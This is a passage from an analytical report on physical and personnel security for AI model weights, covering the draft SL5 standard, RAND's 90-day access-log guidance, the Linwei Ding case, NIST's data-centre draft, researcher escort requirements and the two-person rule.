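Thiergart and colleagues limited this version of the SL5 standard to measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as construction, chip design and staff vetting. The draft adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, but has no section on the catalogue's audit family, which covers the review and protection of records. It also omits the controls for reviewing door logs and keeping visitor records. It therefore doesn't yet specify how a company should seal its door records, how long to keep them or who should review them. The phrase "tamper-evident logging" appears once, in a rule about checking the software on AI chips.

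The task force may still consider door records important, since it plans to build the complete standard on existing government baselines, including FedRAMP High. But FedRAMP is dropping its fixed intervals for reviewing door logs, so a later version of the SL5 standard may have to set its own.

Leaving the retention period for later is reasonable, because an administrator can change it in minutes, but leaving the hardware for later is riskier. Exit readers, latch sensors and controllers that can seal their own event records all need space, power and cables, and every cable entering a Red Zone must pass through the wall without weakening its shielding. A company that builds the room before choosing its logging equipment may have to reopen the wall.

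The protected network also has no outside connection. A company that put its door system on that network could not send tree heads to outside witnesses in the usual way. A separate network for the doors would avoid this, but that too is easier to plan before construction.

The draft's appendix lists five unresolved questions about physical security. Three concern the treatment of electronic emissions, the strength of rack shielding, and the separation of power, cooling and fire suppression between sites. The other two are directly relevant to access records.

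One open question is whether the machines that hold the weights need to be isolated at the rack, room or building level. The answer will affect whether the access log can link a person to particular machines or only to a building.

The other question is whether a company can credibly certify its own Red Zones. In this version of the standard, the chief security officer or site security manager certifies them. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that offers meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, which RAND had considered unnecessary even for SL5. At many companies the site security manager probably also runs the door system, and so would be certifying a site whose records they could alter. An independent check of the logs would help even if the government never accredited the building.

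### A 90-day log and the Google case

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, part of an online guide for organisations that build AI systems, sets a less ambitious level of security but is more specific about records. For computing facilities on a company's own premises, it recommends:

- badge and biometric systems, guards and surveillance
- cameras, and access logging with 90-day retention
- backups that nobody can change, especially of log data
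- multi-factor authentication at critical areas, to reduce the risk from cloned badges and stolen credentials

The guide names biometrics, which the SL5 draft does not, but it gives no interval for reviewing the log.

In the Google case, 90 days of access records would have covered the three known false scans of Linwei Ding's badge. But Ding had also been away for a longer period earlier in 2023, which ended on 25 March. Google learned about his Beijing presentation 279 days later, on about 29 December.

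A 90-day log would have lost its last entries from the absence in late June, and by 29 December it would have gone back only to 30 September. Investigators would have needed to know whether someone had also scanned his badge during the earlier absence, but they could not have found out from this log. There is no public evidence that anyone scanned it then.

A log kept for a year would have gone back to 29 December 2022. For rooms that hold model weights, 90 days therefore seems a sensible minimum, but logs should probably be kept longer.

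In France, biometric door records can usually be kept for only six months, which would rule out keeping them for a year and would have been too short to cover the 279-day gap.

### NIST, the EU code and developers' disclosures

In July, NIST published the first draft of its guidance for AI data centres, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and invited comments until 25 September. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that the draft covers the computing environment and lists insiders among the threats. The draft excludes the site perimeter, the building and personnel, which NIST plans to address through a related initiative. NIST has also included physical and personnel security among the topics for a workshop on AI data centres.

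Wiley expects the finished guidance to influence government contracts even though it is voluntary for private companies. If so, a supplier could for a time have detailed NIST expectations to meet for its software but none for its badge log. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that physical attacks matter more once a company has to plan for capable states, which makes it a little awkward that NIST is covering software first.

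METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample company framework that links to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has headings for security mitigations, their effectiveness and independent external assessors. Door controls could come under those headings, but the headings alone do not commit a developer to a particular kind of access log or a retention period.

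AI developers' published safety policies are similarly broad. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One common element is model weight security, which METR defines as measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights. Outsiders can't learn from such a promise which rooms have access readers, how long the company keeps log entries or who checks them.

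Outsiders therefore have to rely on estimates. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centres and model weights, the leader of the SL5 project guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that none of this was public. IAPS's *After Mythos* similarly describes most leading companies as still vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal attackers. Since SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates, this suggests that many had not fully reached it.

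The task force thanks security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft. This shows that specialists at both companies know about the proposals, but not that either company has adopted them.

### Cost, research speed and vetting

RAND's experts most disputed the SL4 and SL5 measures that would slow down work or change a company's culture. Thiergart and colleagues accept that some of their requirements depart sharply from current practice, but reply that companies need not operate at SL5 now. They want companies to prepare early enough to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo makes a similar case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national programme that would give companies and the government the option of SL5 protection. This answers part of the objection, since a company can postpone the daily inconvenience, but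 it would still have to pay early for expensive building work to keep open an option it may never use.

Protecting fewer places is another way to limit the cost. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities that run finished models under very tight security, with fixed software and restricted physical access. The paper acknowledges that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

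The effect on research is harder to limit. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND replies that researchers can often use the weights through restricted software without copying them, so fewer people need direct access.

The SL5 draft's rules on network access and physical entry conflict. The draft lets researchers run experiments fairly freely on the wider protected network, outside the enclaves that hold the weights. But every terminal on that network must be in a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort. The draft gives no escort ratio, but if each escort could watch five people, 200 researchers without SenL-5 would need 40 SenL-5 holders on duty just as escorts. The alternative is to clear most of the researchers to SenL-5, a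 level meant for custodians of the weights. The draft does not address this conflict. A less strict rule for Red Zones without weights would ease it, but would also weaken the protection of research ideas.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's five levels to research ideas. They conclude that the top two levels would probably change how a company works by requiring isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They say a company can set different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. They advise companies that may eventually need the top levels to start planning the buildings and vetting programmes now.

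Thiergart and colleagues concede more to the objection about vetting than to any other. Applicants would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company would interview candidates for the top two levels, along with their references. It would rescreen SenL-5 holders every 13 months. But a private company can use only the sources lawfully open to it, and the draft leaves open whether these are enough without government help. It also leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and how much monitoring is feasible under laws such as the Illinois biometric act.

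The two-person rule partly compensates for weak vetting, because a single dishonest employee should never be alone with the machines. It works less well against two who cooperate. Suppose a hall has 20 SenL-5 holders, two of them working for the same foreign government, and a computer picks a random pair for each of three shifts a day. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs, so the chance that the two share any given shift is 1 in 190. Over the year's 1,095 shifts, the chance that they share at least one is

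1 − (189/190)¹⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 99.7%

On average, they would be together almost six times. Random rosters stop them from choosing the night, but they can still wait for one when they are together. Under RAND's stricter SL4 measures, neither one person nor a pair should be able to reach the protected machines without further approval. If a site follows that rule, the pair also has to deceive or recruit the approver, so the access log should record the approver's name beside theirs.
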